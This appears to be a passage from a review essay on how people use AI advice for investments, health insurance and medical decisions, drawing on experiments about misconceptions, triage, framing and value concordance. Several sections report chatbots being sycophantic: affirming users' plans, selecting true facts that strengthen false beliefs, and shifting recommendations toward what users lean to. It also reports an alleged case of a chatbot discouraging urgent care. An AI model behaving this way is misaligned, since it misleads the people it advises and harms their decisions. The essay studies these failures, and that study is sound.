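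One result does suggest a mistake. After making their decisions, 27% of participants said that their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the recommendation. This was true for only 3%. Those who wrongly believed it moved their portfolios about 14% of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else. Their belief is a factual error about the investments' outcomes, which is the kind of evidence Bernheim requires before calling a choice mistaken. However, some of them may have formed the belief afterwards to justify their decision.

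### Correcting false beliefs about money

If people misunderstand an investment, an advisor can help by correcting the misunderstanding and leaving the decision to them. *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026) tested this in three experiments. Participants rated their agreement with financial misconceptions from −100 to 100 and then talked with a chatbot about one they believed strongly.

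In one experiment, participants discussed both a misconception and a neutral statement that had no correct answer. Their belief in the misconception fell by about 30 points more than their belief in the neutral statement. The difference was still nearly 18 points after the researchers adjusted for strong beliefs having more room to fall. The change persisted among the participants they contacted again ten days later. Most people ended up closer to neutral than to disagreement, so the conversations made them doubt the misconception without fully rejecting it.

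Another experiment tested whether the chatbot needs to be told to correct people. The comparison group did an unrelated task. The last column shows the approximate share of people whose belief in the misconception rose by at least 5 points.

| Activity | Change in belief, relative to the unrelated task | Belief became stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated task | (comparison) | 11% |
| Writing down reasons for the belief | No detectable change | 20% |
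| Talking to a chatbot told only to discuss the belief | No detectable change | 28% |
| Talking to a chatbot told to correct the belief | 49 points lower | 8% |

The chatbot without corrective instructions left the average belief unchanged but made more people surer of something false. Ross and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o could have supported some users' misconceptions. When they asked it to rate the same misconceptions several times, it agreed with some of them on average and sometimes switched between agreeing and disagreeing. Eric So, one of the researchers, also blames ordinary chatbots' tendency to agree with users, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy.

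The researchers also varied how sophisticated the chatbot's explanations were. Explanations that matched the person's self-reported financial knowledge reduced belief in the misconception by 54 points, and more sophisticated ones worked about as well. Explanations well below the person's level reduced it by only about 26 points, and people found them less convincing. Simplifying every explanation may therefore make a chatbot less effective with people who know more about finance.

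This study can distinguish correction from persuasion better than the pension experiment can, because the beliefs in question were false. But it measured beliefs, not financial decisions. In the compound-interest experiments, people who watched the substance-only video scored much better on a quiz but barely changed the prices they would pay. Someone who becomes unsure about a misconception might likewise invest just as before. To test this, researchers could ask people to price an investment affected by the misconception, in both a complex and a simple frame, before and after the conversation.

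### Advice that left donations unchanged

People's opinion of an advisor can reveal little about its influence. The charity experiment in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* measured how much of a possible £97 lottery prize people would give away after different kinds of advice:

| Source of advice | Average donation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | £25.80 | £21.90 to £29.70 |
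| Another participant | £28.30 | £24.50 to £32.20 |
| Nobody | £30.40 | £26.20 to £34.50 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, yet participants rated ChatGPT as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors. ChatGPT suggested a specific amount in 64% of conversations, compared with 33% for human advisors. When they named an amount, human advisors suggested about £36 on average and ChatGPT £37, both well above what people gave.

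The results are compatible with ChatGPT having reduced the average donation by as much as £10 or raised it by about £1, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate effect. Asking people how much they planned to give before showing them the advice may also have made them less likely to change their minds. Their initial amounts strongly predicted their final ones. People who received no advice stated only a final amount, so the experiment can't show how much they would have changed their minds on their own.

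The advisors may also have given people little reason to reconsider. ChatGPT affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, and human advisors did so in 47%. Both very rarely challenged a plan outright. However, five people changed their donation by more than £50, and four of them reduced it.

The outcome here is the amount donated, and no amount is correct for everyone. A larger effect would have shown that people followed the advice, not that they made better choices. Finding no effect is equally hard to interpret. An experimenter could learn more by checking what people understood about the charity's work and whether correcting a misunderstanding changed how much they gave.

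### Expecting the AI to choose as you would

People may rely on an AI advisor too much because they wrongly expect it to share their preferences. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked participants to make choices about risk, delayed payments, sharing money and strategic games. Participants then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus if their predictions were close.

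In every problem, the average prediction of GPT-4o's choice was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals also tended to predict that GPT-4o would choose as they had. For example, cautious people expected it to choose more cautiously than risk-takers did. People with more experience of AI predicted its choices no more accurately.

He and colleagues describe the two errors with a simple model. Let $a$ be the choice that suits a particular user, $\bar a$ the average of the choices that suit people in general, and $b$ the difference between the AI's choice and that average. The AI will choose $\bar a + b$, but the user expects

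$$\rho\,a + (1-\rho)\,\bar a + r\,b$$

Here $\rho$ measures how much the user projects their own preferences onto the AI, and $r$ measures how much of the difference between the AI and people in general the user anticipates. A user with accurate beliefs has $\rho = 0$ and $r = 1$.

Suppose that a cautious investor wants 30% in stocks, the average person wants 50%, and the AI would choose 70%. If $\rho$ is 0.5 and $r$ is 0.25, the investor expects the AI to choose

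$$0.5 \times 30 + 0.5 \times 50 + 0.25 \times 20 = 45\%$$

The investor thinks the AI will miss their ideal by 15 points, when it will actually miss by 40.

Improving an AI can make its users worse off if they underestimate its errors. Suppose a user with average preferences would miss their ideal by 10 points when deciding alone. An AI would miss by 22 points, but the user expects it to miss by only half that, 11 points, and so decides alone. The company then improves the AI so that it misses by 18 points. The user now expects it to miss by 9 points, lets it decide, and ends up 18 points from their ideal instead of 10.

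The model is about people handing a decision over to an AI, which they rarely do with their finances at present. People who use an AI advisor can still reject a recommendation that looks wrong, but they have less reason to check it if they assume it reflects their preferences. GPT-4o is also old, and newer AIs may make choices closer to what people expect. He and colleagues think people will still project their own preferences onto AI, because people with different preferences would still make different predictions about the same AI.

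The experiment measures how accurate people's beliefs about the AI are. It doesn't observe anyone following advice, and the loss from relying on the AI is derived from the model. But it identifies a mistake that compliance figures wouldn't show, because a user can willingly follow a recommendation while misunderstanding whose preferences it serves.

### Describing preferences or showing choices

An advisor needs information about a user's preferences to tailor its recommendations. Users can describe those preferences in words or show the advisor their past choices. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two methods in a study of 267 US adults.

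Participants chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI that would make similar choices for them. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received a person's 13 choices, and another received the person's instructions. Both copies then predicted what that person would choose from 13 new pairs. The participants also made these new choices themselves, without knowing that the researchers would use them to test the AI.

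The copy given past choices predicted 74% of the new ones correctly, compared with 71% for the copy given written instructions. The difference is less than half a question out of 13, but two past choices were enough to match the written instructions. Results with GPT-5.4 were similar.

People's written instructions worked less well than the full set of choices, apparently because of how people write about their preferences. When an AI wrote the instructions, they worked about as well as the choices. The disadvantage of written instructions was greatest for people whose choices often departed from expected utility theory, perhaps because such patterns are hard to put into words.

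The better method also varied from person to person. About half of the participants did better by showing their choices, a quarter did better by writing instructions, and the rest did equally well with both. When they had to pick one method for the AI to use, they chose the better one no more often than chance.

Ellis and Huang score an AI by whether its choices match the person's own later choices. This measure is closer to the person's own standards than a payoff or a model portfolio, but it rewards an AI for copying mistakes. Some of the lottery pairs included an option that was worse by the dominance test for gambles. If a participant picked that option, the AI got credit for picking it too and lost a point for avoiding it.

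An AI advisor could reduce this problem by learning from choices that are presented simply, which the user is more likely to understand. Before recommending a pension fund, for example, it could ask the user to choose between a few pairs of plainly stated retirement incomes, including what each would be if markets did badly. Ellis and Huang's result suggests that even a couple of such choices might be informative, although they tested lotteries and not pensions.

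## What people do with AI advice on health and health insurance

A health plan costs its premium plus whatever the member pays out of pocket for care. If two plans offer the same doctors and the same protection, nearly everyone would prefer the cheaper one, so researchers can put a dollar figure on many insurance mistakes without knowing much about the buyer. They can rarely do this for medical treatments, because patients with the same illness may reasonably want different things.

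### A tool for people who sell health plans

Gruber, Handel and colleagues (2020), in *Managing Intelligence*, studied a large private exchange that sells plans under Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people. Each customer had a phone appointment with a randomly assigned agent, who helped them choose from about a dozen plans. In 2015 few agents used software to compare plans. By 2017 the exchange had built a tool from the company Picwell into the agents' enrolment screens, and agents had to request its recommendations for every customer. The study covers about 31,000 customers in 2015 and 28,000 in 2017.

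The tool was not a chatbot. It predicted a customer's medical spending from their age, sex and prescriptions, applied each plan's rules to work out what the customer would pay, and gave every plan a score from 0 to 100. The economists used the same cost predictions to measure mistakes. If $P_j$ is the yearly premium of plan $j$ and $E(O_j)$ is the customer's expected out-of-pocket spending under it, the error from choosing plan $c$ is

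$$\big[P_c + E(O_c)\big] - \min_j \big[P_j + E(O_j)\big]$$

The average error fell from $1,261 in 2015 to $895 in 2017. Some of the improvement came from changes in the plans on offer, so the economists also estimated what the average error would have been in 2017 if customers and their agents had weighed the plans as they did in 2015. The estimate was $1,173, which puts the gain from weighing the plans differently at $278 per customer.

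Most of the change was in how people weighed premiums against out-of-pocket costs. In 2015, customers and agents chose as if a dollar of premium mattered as much as $6.50 of expected out-of-pocket spending. In 2017, they weighed the two about equally. This resembles a test of framing invariance, because a dollar is worth the same whether buyers see it listed as a premium or have to work it out from the deductible. Caution doesn't explain the 2015 choices, since cautious people should mind an uncertain out-of-pocket cost more than a certain premium.

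Agents didn't just follow the tool's recommendations. The tool didn't account for how many doctors each plan covered, but this mattered at least as much to people's choices in 2017 as before. Many customers also continued to choose Kaiser Permanente, an insurer that runs its own medical care, when it cost a few hundred dollars more. When it cost over $1,000 more, the share who chose it fell from 61% to 25%.

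The weakest agents improved most:

| Agents, ranked by their customers' errors in 2015 | Average error in 2015 | Estimated gain by 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Best fifth | $893 | −$55 |
| Second | $1,086 | $118 |
| Third | $1,213 | $133 |
| Fourth | $1,369 | $305 |
| Worst fifth | $1,734 | $354 |

Some agents in the bottom group were probably just unlucky in 2015 and would have improved anyway. Gruber and colleagues repeated the analysis with agents who had many customers, for whom luck matters less, and got similar results.

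There are reasons to doubt the $278 figure. Every agent had the tool in 2017, so there was no comparison group that year, and the agents also received training. The measure favours the tool as well, because anyone who follows its cost predictions will score well even if the predictions are wrong. All four economists also owned stakes in Picwell.

Whether customers kept their plans is a more independent test. The next year, 3.2% of people in their top-scored plan switched, compared with 8.4% of those in plans that scored below 75. But people who accept a recommendation may differ from people who reject it, so the economists used the random assignment of customers to agents. They report that customers were 7 percentage points less likely to switch if their agent's typical plan score was one standard deviation higher. That figure can't be right as stated, because the same analysis gives a coefficient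 of 0.84 for customers of one insurer, which is too large to be a change in probability when so few people switched. If the coefficients come from a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, the effect still favours the tool but is less than 1 percentage point.

Gruber and colleagues also point out that better individual choices can harm the market. If sick people get better at finding generous plans, those plans cost more to run, and their premiums may rise for everyone.

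### Information compared with a recommendation

A randomized trial gives better evidence about what happens when people use such a tool themselves. *How do Humans Interact with Algorithms?* (Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale, 2019) reports one from late 2016 that offered help to Californians aged 66 to 85 who were choosing Medicare prescription-drug plans. One group saw a list of plans, each with a personal cost estimate and an official quality rating of up to five stars. Another saw the same list with an algorithm's score for each plan and the label "recommended for you" on the top three. The control group got a reminder and links to public resources.

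The researchers randomized 1,185 people, and 928 answered the final survey. The table shows the effect of being offered each version, so the fifth of people who never logged in are still counted.

| Outcome | Control group | Information only | Information and recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched plans | 28% | +1 point | +8 points |
| Very satisfied with the process | 39% | +6 points | +8 points |
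| Reduction in expected cost | $112 | roughly $45 more | $94 more |

None of the effects of information alone was distinguishable from zero, and the difference in switching between the two versions was only weakly significant. Both versions listed the plans in order of the algorithm's score, so people in the information group who picked from the top of the list were following a recommendation without knowing it. The comparison may therefore understate the effect of a recommendation.

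The score only combined the cost estimate and the star rating, which both groups could see. So if the recommendation changed people's choices, it probably changed how they weighed those facts. Bundorf and colleagues estimated that people in the information group valued an extra star at $740, and that people who also saw recommendations valued it at $257 less. The published version, *How Do Consumers Interact with Digital Expert Advice?* (2024), reports that recommendations reduced the value people placed on an extra star by 37% and on the most popular brand by 14%.

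It's hard to say whether this is an improvement. A better cost estimate corrects a factual misunderstanding, so an analyst using Bernheim's approach could count the resulting change as a gain. But the designers decided how the score weighed cost against star ratings, and they didn't adjust it for individual tastes. Someone who came to care less about stars may have realised that the ratings were a poor guide to the service they would get, or may have simply deferred to the score. To tell which, the researchers would have needed to ask people what they thought the stars measured.

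Of the 29,451 patients the researchers invited, those whom a statistical model predicted would respond most to the tool were the least likely to sign up. The patients who joined were younger, healthier and more likely to be white, and 96% of them had used their clinic's online records in the past three years, compared with 69% of everyone invited. Among those who joined, active shoppers were more likely to log in. One advantage of giving a tool to agents is that they can use it for every customer, including those who wouldn't sign up for it themselves.

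Chatbots may now be taking over some of this work. *Among insured Americans who use artificial intelligence (AI) for medical advice* (2026), a survey by the online insurance marketplace eHealth, found that 34% of insured Americans had used AI to help them understand health insurance. Medicare's website has a page, *Conversational artificial intelligence (AI) apps*, about apps that can connect to a person's benefits and health records. A connected app could have the drug list that Bundorf's tool relied on. Without that list, a chatbot can explain what a deductible is but can't determine which plan will be cheapest.

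### Deciding whether to see a doctor

According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), 41% of people who use AI for health information say a major reason is to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider. EMARKETER's *Consumers are letting chatbot advice decide whether they seek care* (2026) reports on an eHealth survey in which 37% of people who used AI for health guidance said it had led them not to get care, and 30% said it had led them to get care.

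Those figures can't show whether people made better decisions. The 37% includes both people who avoided a pointless appointment and people who stayed home with a serious condition. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) describes lawsuits that allege the second outcome, including one in which a Florida man claims that ChatGPT discouraged him from getting treatment before a pulmonary embolism nearly killed him.

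People don't always follow a chatbot's health advice. In a 2025 survey by Yun and Bickmore, *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, 30 of 63 chatbot users had followed it, and only 12 had checked it elsewhere. Both rates were lower than for search engines and health websites.

In the largest recent experiment with real symptoms, *SymptomAI*, Google researchers Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to one of five versions of a chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do. The other four asked follow-up questions before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. The researchers judged accuracy by whether the top five included the diagnosis the person later reported getting from a clinician. The versions that asked questions were about 28% more accurate on average than the one that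 let users lead. It made little difference whether the questions came from a standard medical interview or the AI chose them.

Clinicians who read the same conversations were less accurate than the AI, though they couldn't ask questions. Only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis, so the accuracy figures leave out everyone who got better without seeing a clinician. The model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is also old. More importantly for judging advice, the researchers scored the AI's list of diagnoses and not what people did after reading it, so the results don't show whether someone who saw the right diagnosis in fourth place took it seriously.

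In an earlier study led by researchers at Oxford and first released in 2025, Bean and colleagues gave medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the public. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) report in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* that the models alone identified the correct condition in 94.9% of scenarios, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. People with a chatbot did no better than a control group who used any other source they chose. Breda and colleagues attribute the drop largely to people leaving out or misdescribing relevant information. The models, which included GPT-4o, are long out of date, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current chatbots.

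The problem hasn't gone away, though. In July 2026, Hua and colleagues tested more recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four scripted cases that began with a vague message. In one, the patient writes that they are throwing up and may have food poisoning. They later reveal that they have diabetes and skipped their insulin, which could make this a life-threatening emergency. All three models began with home-care advice, and none asked about chronic illness or regular medication.

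In 9 of 12 conversations across the four cases, the models gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any question. A short instruction to ask questions first reduced this to zero. Even then, only one of the three models immediately asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medication. The researchers ran each conversation once and wrote the cases to expose this weakness, so the 9 in 12 figure doesn't estimate how often this happens to real patients. Most models eventually corrected a dangerous plan, such as going to sleep, once the patient mentioned it, but a real patient may stop reading after the advice to eat bland food.

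*Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues of how patients' intentions and actual care changed after they used an AI symptom checker. The study found less uncertainty and more appropriate use of care. These measures are closer to the outcome that matters than a diagnosis score is. However, people may change their plans because their symptoms got better or worse, so the strongest test would compare them with similar patients who had no symptom checker.

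### Where a correct answer exists

Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care. An evaluator can usually mark it right or wrong, even though patients differ in what a visit costs them. Let $p$ be the chance that the problem is serious, $L$ the harm from delay if it is, and $c$ the cost of going to the emergency department. Going is worthwhile if

$$pL > c \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{c}{L}$$

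Suppose two patients would each pay $100,000 to avoid the harm, and the visit costs one of them $200 and the other $2,000. The first should go if the chance of harm is above 0.2%, and the second if it is above 2%. Both should go if the chance is 30%, and both should stay home if it is one in 10,000. The patient's preferences affect the right choice only when the chance is between 0.2% and 2%.

An evaluator can count two errors, rating a case as less urgent than it is and rating it as more urgent, and advisors can make both. *CARE-Bench* cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, rated 51.6% of clear emergencies as less urgent than they were and 64.8% of minor problems as more urgent. Laypeople aren't reliable at judging urgency either. A review cited in *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events*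 found four studies of laypeople, whose accuracy ranged from 47% to 62%. The figures for ChatGPT Health and for laypeople come from different cases, so they don't show whether a worried person should trust their own judgment or the chatbot's.

The best treatment often depends on the patient's preferences. For example, two men might have the same slow-growing prostate cancer. Surgery would remove it but might leave them incontinent, while monitoring avoids that risk but leaves the cancer in place. One man might choose surgery because he can't sleep knowing the cancer is there, while the other might choose monitoring because he would accept some extra danger to avoid the side effects. A benchmark with one correct answer would count one of these choices as wrong, even though both fit the men's preferences.

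### Does the treatment fit the patient?

Researchers have faced this problem for decades when studying decision aids, which are leaflets, videos or programs that prepare patients for a choice. They often test whether a patient knows the main facts, ask how much the patient cares about each thing the treatments affect, and check whether the chosen treatment fits those priorities (value concordance).

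One way to calculate it is to estimate how patients' priorities predict their choices. Suppose each man rates two goals from 0 to 10, where $g_1$ is the importance of removing the cancer and $g_2$ is the importance of avoiding side effects. The researcher might find that the probability of choosing surgery is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.5\,(g_1-g_2)}}$$

A man who rates the goals 9 and 5 has a predicted probability of 88%, so surgery counts as a match for him. For a man who rates them 4 and 8, the probability is 12%, so monitoring counts as a match. The researcher then compares the share of matches among patients who had an AI advisor with the share among patients who didn't.

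This method is weak because its formula comes from choices that patients actually made. If every surgeon in the region pushes surgery, the formula will predict surgery for nearly everyone, and men who were talked into it will count as matches. Recommender systems have the same defect. Researchers can reduce it by estimating the formula from patients who passed a knowledge test, or by deciding beforehand which priorities favour which treatment. As with simple-frame prices, they should also collect the ratings before the patient talks to the advisor.

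Concordance is different from feeling sure. Bundorf and colleagues measured decision conflict on an established scale, with nine questions about people's confidence, support and understanding of risks. The tool had no detectable effect on their scores, although people who saw recommendations were more satisfied with the process. Even a clear improvement would be ambiguous, because a patient who is confidently wrong reports little conflict. The same problem applies to *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), a study offered to 5,960 US adults. People who used a structured chatbot were more likely to say they felt prepared for their appointment than people who used an ordinary one. They answered the survey right after the conversation, before deciding anything with a doctor.

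Counting how many people accept a test or treatment doesn't show whether they made good decisions. In *Development and feasibility testing of a conversational chatbot supporting genetic education*, a pilot trial on hereditary cancer, 11 of 15 patients given a chatbot had genetic testing, compared with 1 of 13 without it. The researchers found no incorrect information in the chat logs. Two of the other patients with the chatbot reached a decision and did not request a test kit. They may have chosen as well as the 11 who were tested, since some people would rather not know their risk.

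An advisor can only help patients act on their priorities if its advice responds to those priorities. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested whether advice from four models did so, using one cancer case and one cardiology case. Some prompts included a statement of the patient's priorities, such as preferring quality of life over length of life, and others included none. The model then recommended a treatment and rated the treatment's aggressiveness from 1 to 5.

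| Model | Average rating with no stated preference | Average shift after a stated preference | Shifts in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 63% |

Every reply acknowledged the patient's values, so a patient reading it could not have told that the recommendation had barely changed. The choice of model affected the recommendation more than most of what patients said. GPT-5.2's recommendations started 1.5 points higher than Claude's or Gemini's, while a stated preference moved them by about 0.6 points. Asking GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before answering didn't help.

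Basu describes the shifts as 3% to 7% of the maximum possible, but a shift of 0.5 to 1.1 points on a scale with a range of 4 is 13% to 27%. It is also unclear how large a shift should be, since a good advisor might recommend a treatment to nearly everyone if it is much better medically. The study used only two cases, ran each prompt once, and had the models rate their own advice, so it is more a pilot of the method than an evaluation of these models, which have since had successors. The method is worth keeping because it tests whether the advisor responds to what the patient wants, which medical exam questions can't test.

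### Survival figures and mortality figures

"Ninety of 100 patients survive this operation" and "ten of 100 patients die" describe the same risk. An advisor should give the same recommendation after either sentence, and a patient who has talked to a good advisor should be less influenced by which one they read.

People's choices depend strongly on whether outcomes are described as lives saved or as deaths. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) repeated a question by Tversky and Kahneman with more than 2,000 people. In the question, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. On a scale from 1 to 6, where higher numbers favour the gamble, the average answer was 2.85 when the question described the outcomes as lives saved and 3.84 when it described them as deaths.

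A reversal like this doesn't show that anyone was harmed. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) points out that both programmes save 200 people on average, so someone who cares only about the expected number of survivors loses nothing by changing their answer. To learn how much the wording harms people, a researcher has to measure how strongly they prefer one option, as the two-price measure does.

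Several groups have tested whether models give consistent advice. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) describes a clean design for testing this in high-stakes decisions. The chance of a good outcome is 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, and the prompt states either that chance or the chance that the good outcome won't happen. Testing a range of probabilities is useful because an advisor may be consistent when one option is obviously better but inconsistent when the choice is close.

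*This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) varied the phrasing of patients' questions about treatments. The phrasing affected whether the models' answers presented the evidence as favourable, and the effect was about two and a half times as large in conversations with several turns as in single questions. Replacing medical jargon with plain language did not detectably change this effect. Describing the evidence differently depending on the phrasing is a clearer failure than changing a recommendation, because a patient's phrasing can't alter what clinical trials found.

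In Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, ChatGPT Health often changed its advice in borderline cases when family or friends played down the symptoms, mostly towards less urgent care. It is hard to judge whether these changes were mistakes, because a relative who has seen the patient may know something that justifies a small change. An evaluator could separate justified changes from undue deference by having the relative add a fact in some cases ("she was walking around an hour ago") and only an opinion in others ("she always exaggerates").

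All of these tests examine the advisor alone. To test whether it helps patients, researchers could randomly give people survival or mortality figures for an operation, and randomly give some of them an advisor as well. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Share who choose surgery | Survival figures | Mortality figures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advisor | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
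| Advisor that explains both figures | 72% | 68% | 4 points |
| Advisor that recommends surgery to everyone | 95% | 95% | 0 points |

The pushy advisor scores higher on consistency. Neither sentence about the operation is more complicated than the other, so the analyst can't treat one group's choices as the correct benchmark and must also measure value concordance, the share of patients whose treatment fits their priorities. If the explaining advisor raises that share and the pushy one lowers it, the ranking reverses.

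Some medical facts have a simple frame, and the two-price measure applies more directly to them. A patient who reads "Your risk of a stroke is 2 in 1,000, and this pill reduces it by 50%" has to calculate the pill's effect. The simple frame gives the result: "Of 1,000 people like you, two will have a stroke without the pill and one will have a stroke with it." Suppose a patient would pay $40 a month for the pill after reading the first description and $10 after the second. An advisor that lowers the first price to about $10 has corrected a misunderstanding.

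## When the advisor agrees with the user

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to tell users what they already think or want to hear. It can develop unintentionally because companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, cite evidence that people can favour answers that agree with them even when those answers are no more truthful. A saver who mentions leaning towards a fund may then get mostly reasons to buy it.

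### How true facts can strengthen a false belief

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that this can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose a fund manager has beaten the market in 10 of the past 20 years. An investor thinks there is a 60% chance that the manager is skilled, which would mean beating the market in 80% of years, and a 40% chance that the manager is average and beats it in half of them. The investor tells a chatbot that the manager seems skilled. The chatbot replies with ten real years that fit this view, eight good and two bad. If the investor takes these as a fair sample, the odds that the manager is skilled become

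$$\frac{0.6}{0.4}\times\left(\frac{0.8}{0.5}\right)^{8}\times\left(\frac{0.2}{0.5}\right)^{2}\approx 10.3$$

which is a probability of 91%. Ten years with the true mix of five good and five bad would have lowered it to 14%. The chatbot stated nothing false, and the investor's only mistake was to assume that it hadn't chosen the years to fit.

Batista and Griffiths also prove that the average belief in a group doesn't change. If 60 of 100 such investors say the manager is skilled and 40 say the manager is average, and each gets evidence that matches their answer, the group's average belief that the manager is skilled stays at 60%, while each investor becomes more certain of their own answer.

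In one experiment based on a classic puzzle, 557 people saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. A chatbot running GPT-5.1 gave them further examples over three rounds. When the chatbot had no instructions about which examples to choose, 5.9% of participants found the rule, and confidence rose by 5 points on a 100-point scale. When it gave random examples that fitted the true rule, 29.5% found it, and confidence fell by 57 points.

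The puzzle suits the argument unusually well because most people guess a rule narrower than the true one, such as "even numbers going up by two", and examples that fit the narrower rule can never show that the guess is wrong. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether the ordinary chatbot was worse than no chatbot.

### What agreement does to each measure

The earlier pair both value "$20 in 36 days" at $15 but would pay $11 and $19 for the equivalent investment. Suppose each tells a chatbot which way they are leaning and gets supporting reasons. If the reasons don't change what they would pay, each amount stays $4 away from $15. If the reasons move them to $10 and $20, the average is still $15, but both gaps grow to $5. With every price from $0 to $20 equally likely, each person's expected loss then rises from 40 cents to about 63 cents.

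Unlike a persuasive advisor, which moves everyone the same way, a sycophantic advisor moves people apart, so the harm may not show up in average prices. Results on stability tests and decision-conflict scales could even improve, as they could with any advisor that makes people overconfident. Results on other measures depend on what the user had in mind at the start. A user who was about to buy a dominated fund will probably still buy it, and one whose choices were already consistent will stay consistent.

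### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann tested for this divergence in a preregistered experiment with 1,510 US adults in March 2026. The 30 tasks came from earlier work by Benjamin Enke and co-authors and included dividing money between savings and a stock fund, estimating a tax bill, and sharing money with a stranger. Each participant did ten tasks. For each one, they read the task, said which of two directions they leaned, and then either decided alone or first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes.

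The chatbot had two versions, each running on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o. The ordinary version had instructions meant to resemble ChatGPT's usual style. The more sycophantic version had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. Another AI model checked which of 201 listed arguments came up in each conversation. Of the arguments that came up, 62% supported the user's leaning in the ordinary version and 77% did in the more sycophantic version.

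The main outcome was the distance between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. Without a chatbot, the two groups ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart. The table shows how each chatbot changed this and other outcomes, in standard deviations:

| Change compared with no chatbot | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the two groups' choices | −0.22 | −0.03 |
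| Average error, 7 tasks with a correct answer | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| Certainty about the decision, same 7 tasks | +0.16 | +0.17 |
| Certainty about the decision, other 23 tasks | +0.13 | +0.20 |

The ordinary chatbot therefore brought people closer together, even though it mostly agreed with them. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push the groups apart. Only one task, pricing two bags of coffee, showed even weak signs of the groups moving apart.

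The 0.22 effect is probably an overestimate. Three of the tasks had only two options, where almost any change of mind brings the groups closer together. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced those choices with how certain people were about which option was better, the effect fell to 0.14, which is still clearly different from zero.

The more sycophantic chatbot comes closer to what people fear. The groups stayed about as far apart as they were without a chatbot, but it raised certainty most in the tasks with no correct answer. Unlike the ordinary chatbot, it also made people surer that the side they first leaned towards was right. Its effect on errors is also uncertain, because the improvement shrinks to 0.04 and could be due to chance after adjusting for differences between people and tasks.

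### Why a biased advisor can still inform

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and allow for it. In their model, the chatbot has an honest estimate of the best choice and shifts it by $\beta$ in the direction the user is leaning. The user expects a shift of $\hat\beta$, subtracts it, and gives what remains a weight of $w$. If two users start a distance $\Delta\mu$ apart, advice changes that distance by

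$$w\,[\,2(\beta-\hat\beta)-\Delta\mu\,]$$

Suppose one investor would put 70% in stocks and another 30%. The chatbot's honest estimate for both is 50%, and each investor gives the corrected advice the same weight as their own view:

| Actual shift | Expected shift | Recommendations | Final choices | Distance apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | | | 70% and 30% | 40 points |
| 10 points | 10 points | 60% and 40% | 60% and 40% | 20 points |
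| 10 points | None | 60% and 40% | 65% and 35% | 30 points |
| 30 points | 10 points | 80% and 20% | 70% and 30% | 40 points |
| 50 points | 10 points | 100% and 0% | 80% and 20% | 60 points |

Agreement does harm only when it goes well beyond what users expect. This fits the finding that the more sycophantic chatbot cancelled the convergence. It also fits the finding that people who use AI at least weekly converged more than those who use it less, though the two groups may differ in other ways. By contrast, the investor in the fund-manager example expects no slant at all.

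Some independent evidence suggests that people notice sycophantic advice. In the charity experiment in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants correctly rated ChatGPT's advice as more sycophantic than human advice.

### Is moving closer together an improvement?

Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that current AI advice "tends to improve rather than harm judgment". The smaller errors support this for the seven tasks with a correct answer. The evidence is much weaker for the other 23 tasks, because the model above assumes that the same choice is right for both users, which is often untrue.

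Suppose one person would pay $11 for an investment and another $19, and after talking to a chatbot they would pay $13 and $17. If both value the plainly described payout at $15, the chatbot has halved each person's error. If they value it at $11 and $19, because one needs cash soon and the other doesn't, their original prices were right and the chatbot has introduced a $2 error in each. Their choices converge by the same amount in both cases, and the experiment can't distinguish the cases because it described each decision in only one way. Participants did become more certain that they had made the best decision for themselves, but the more sycophantic chatbot raised that certainty even further.

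Researchers could settle this by running an experiment with paired prices that also asks people which way they lean, and checking whether each person moves towards their own simple-frame price.

### Eager investors and obvious frauds

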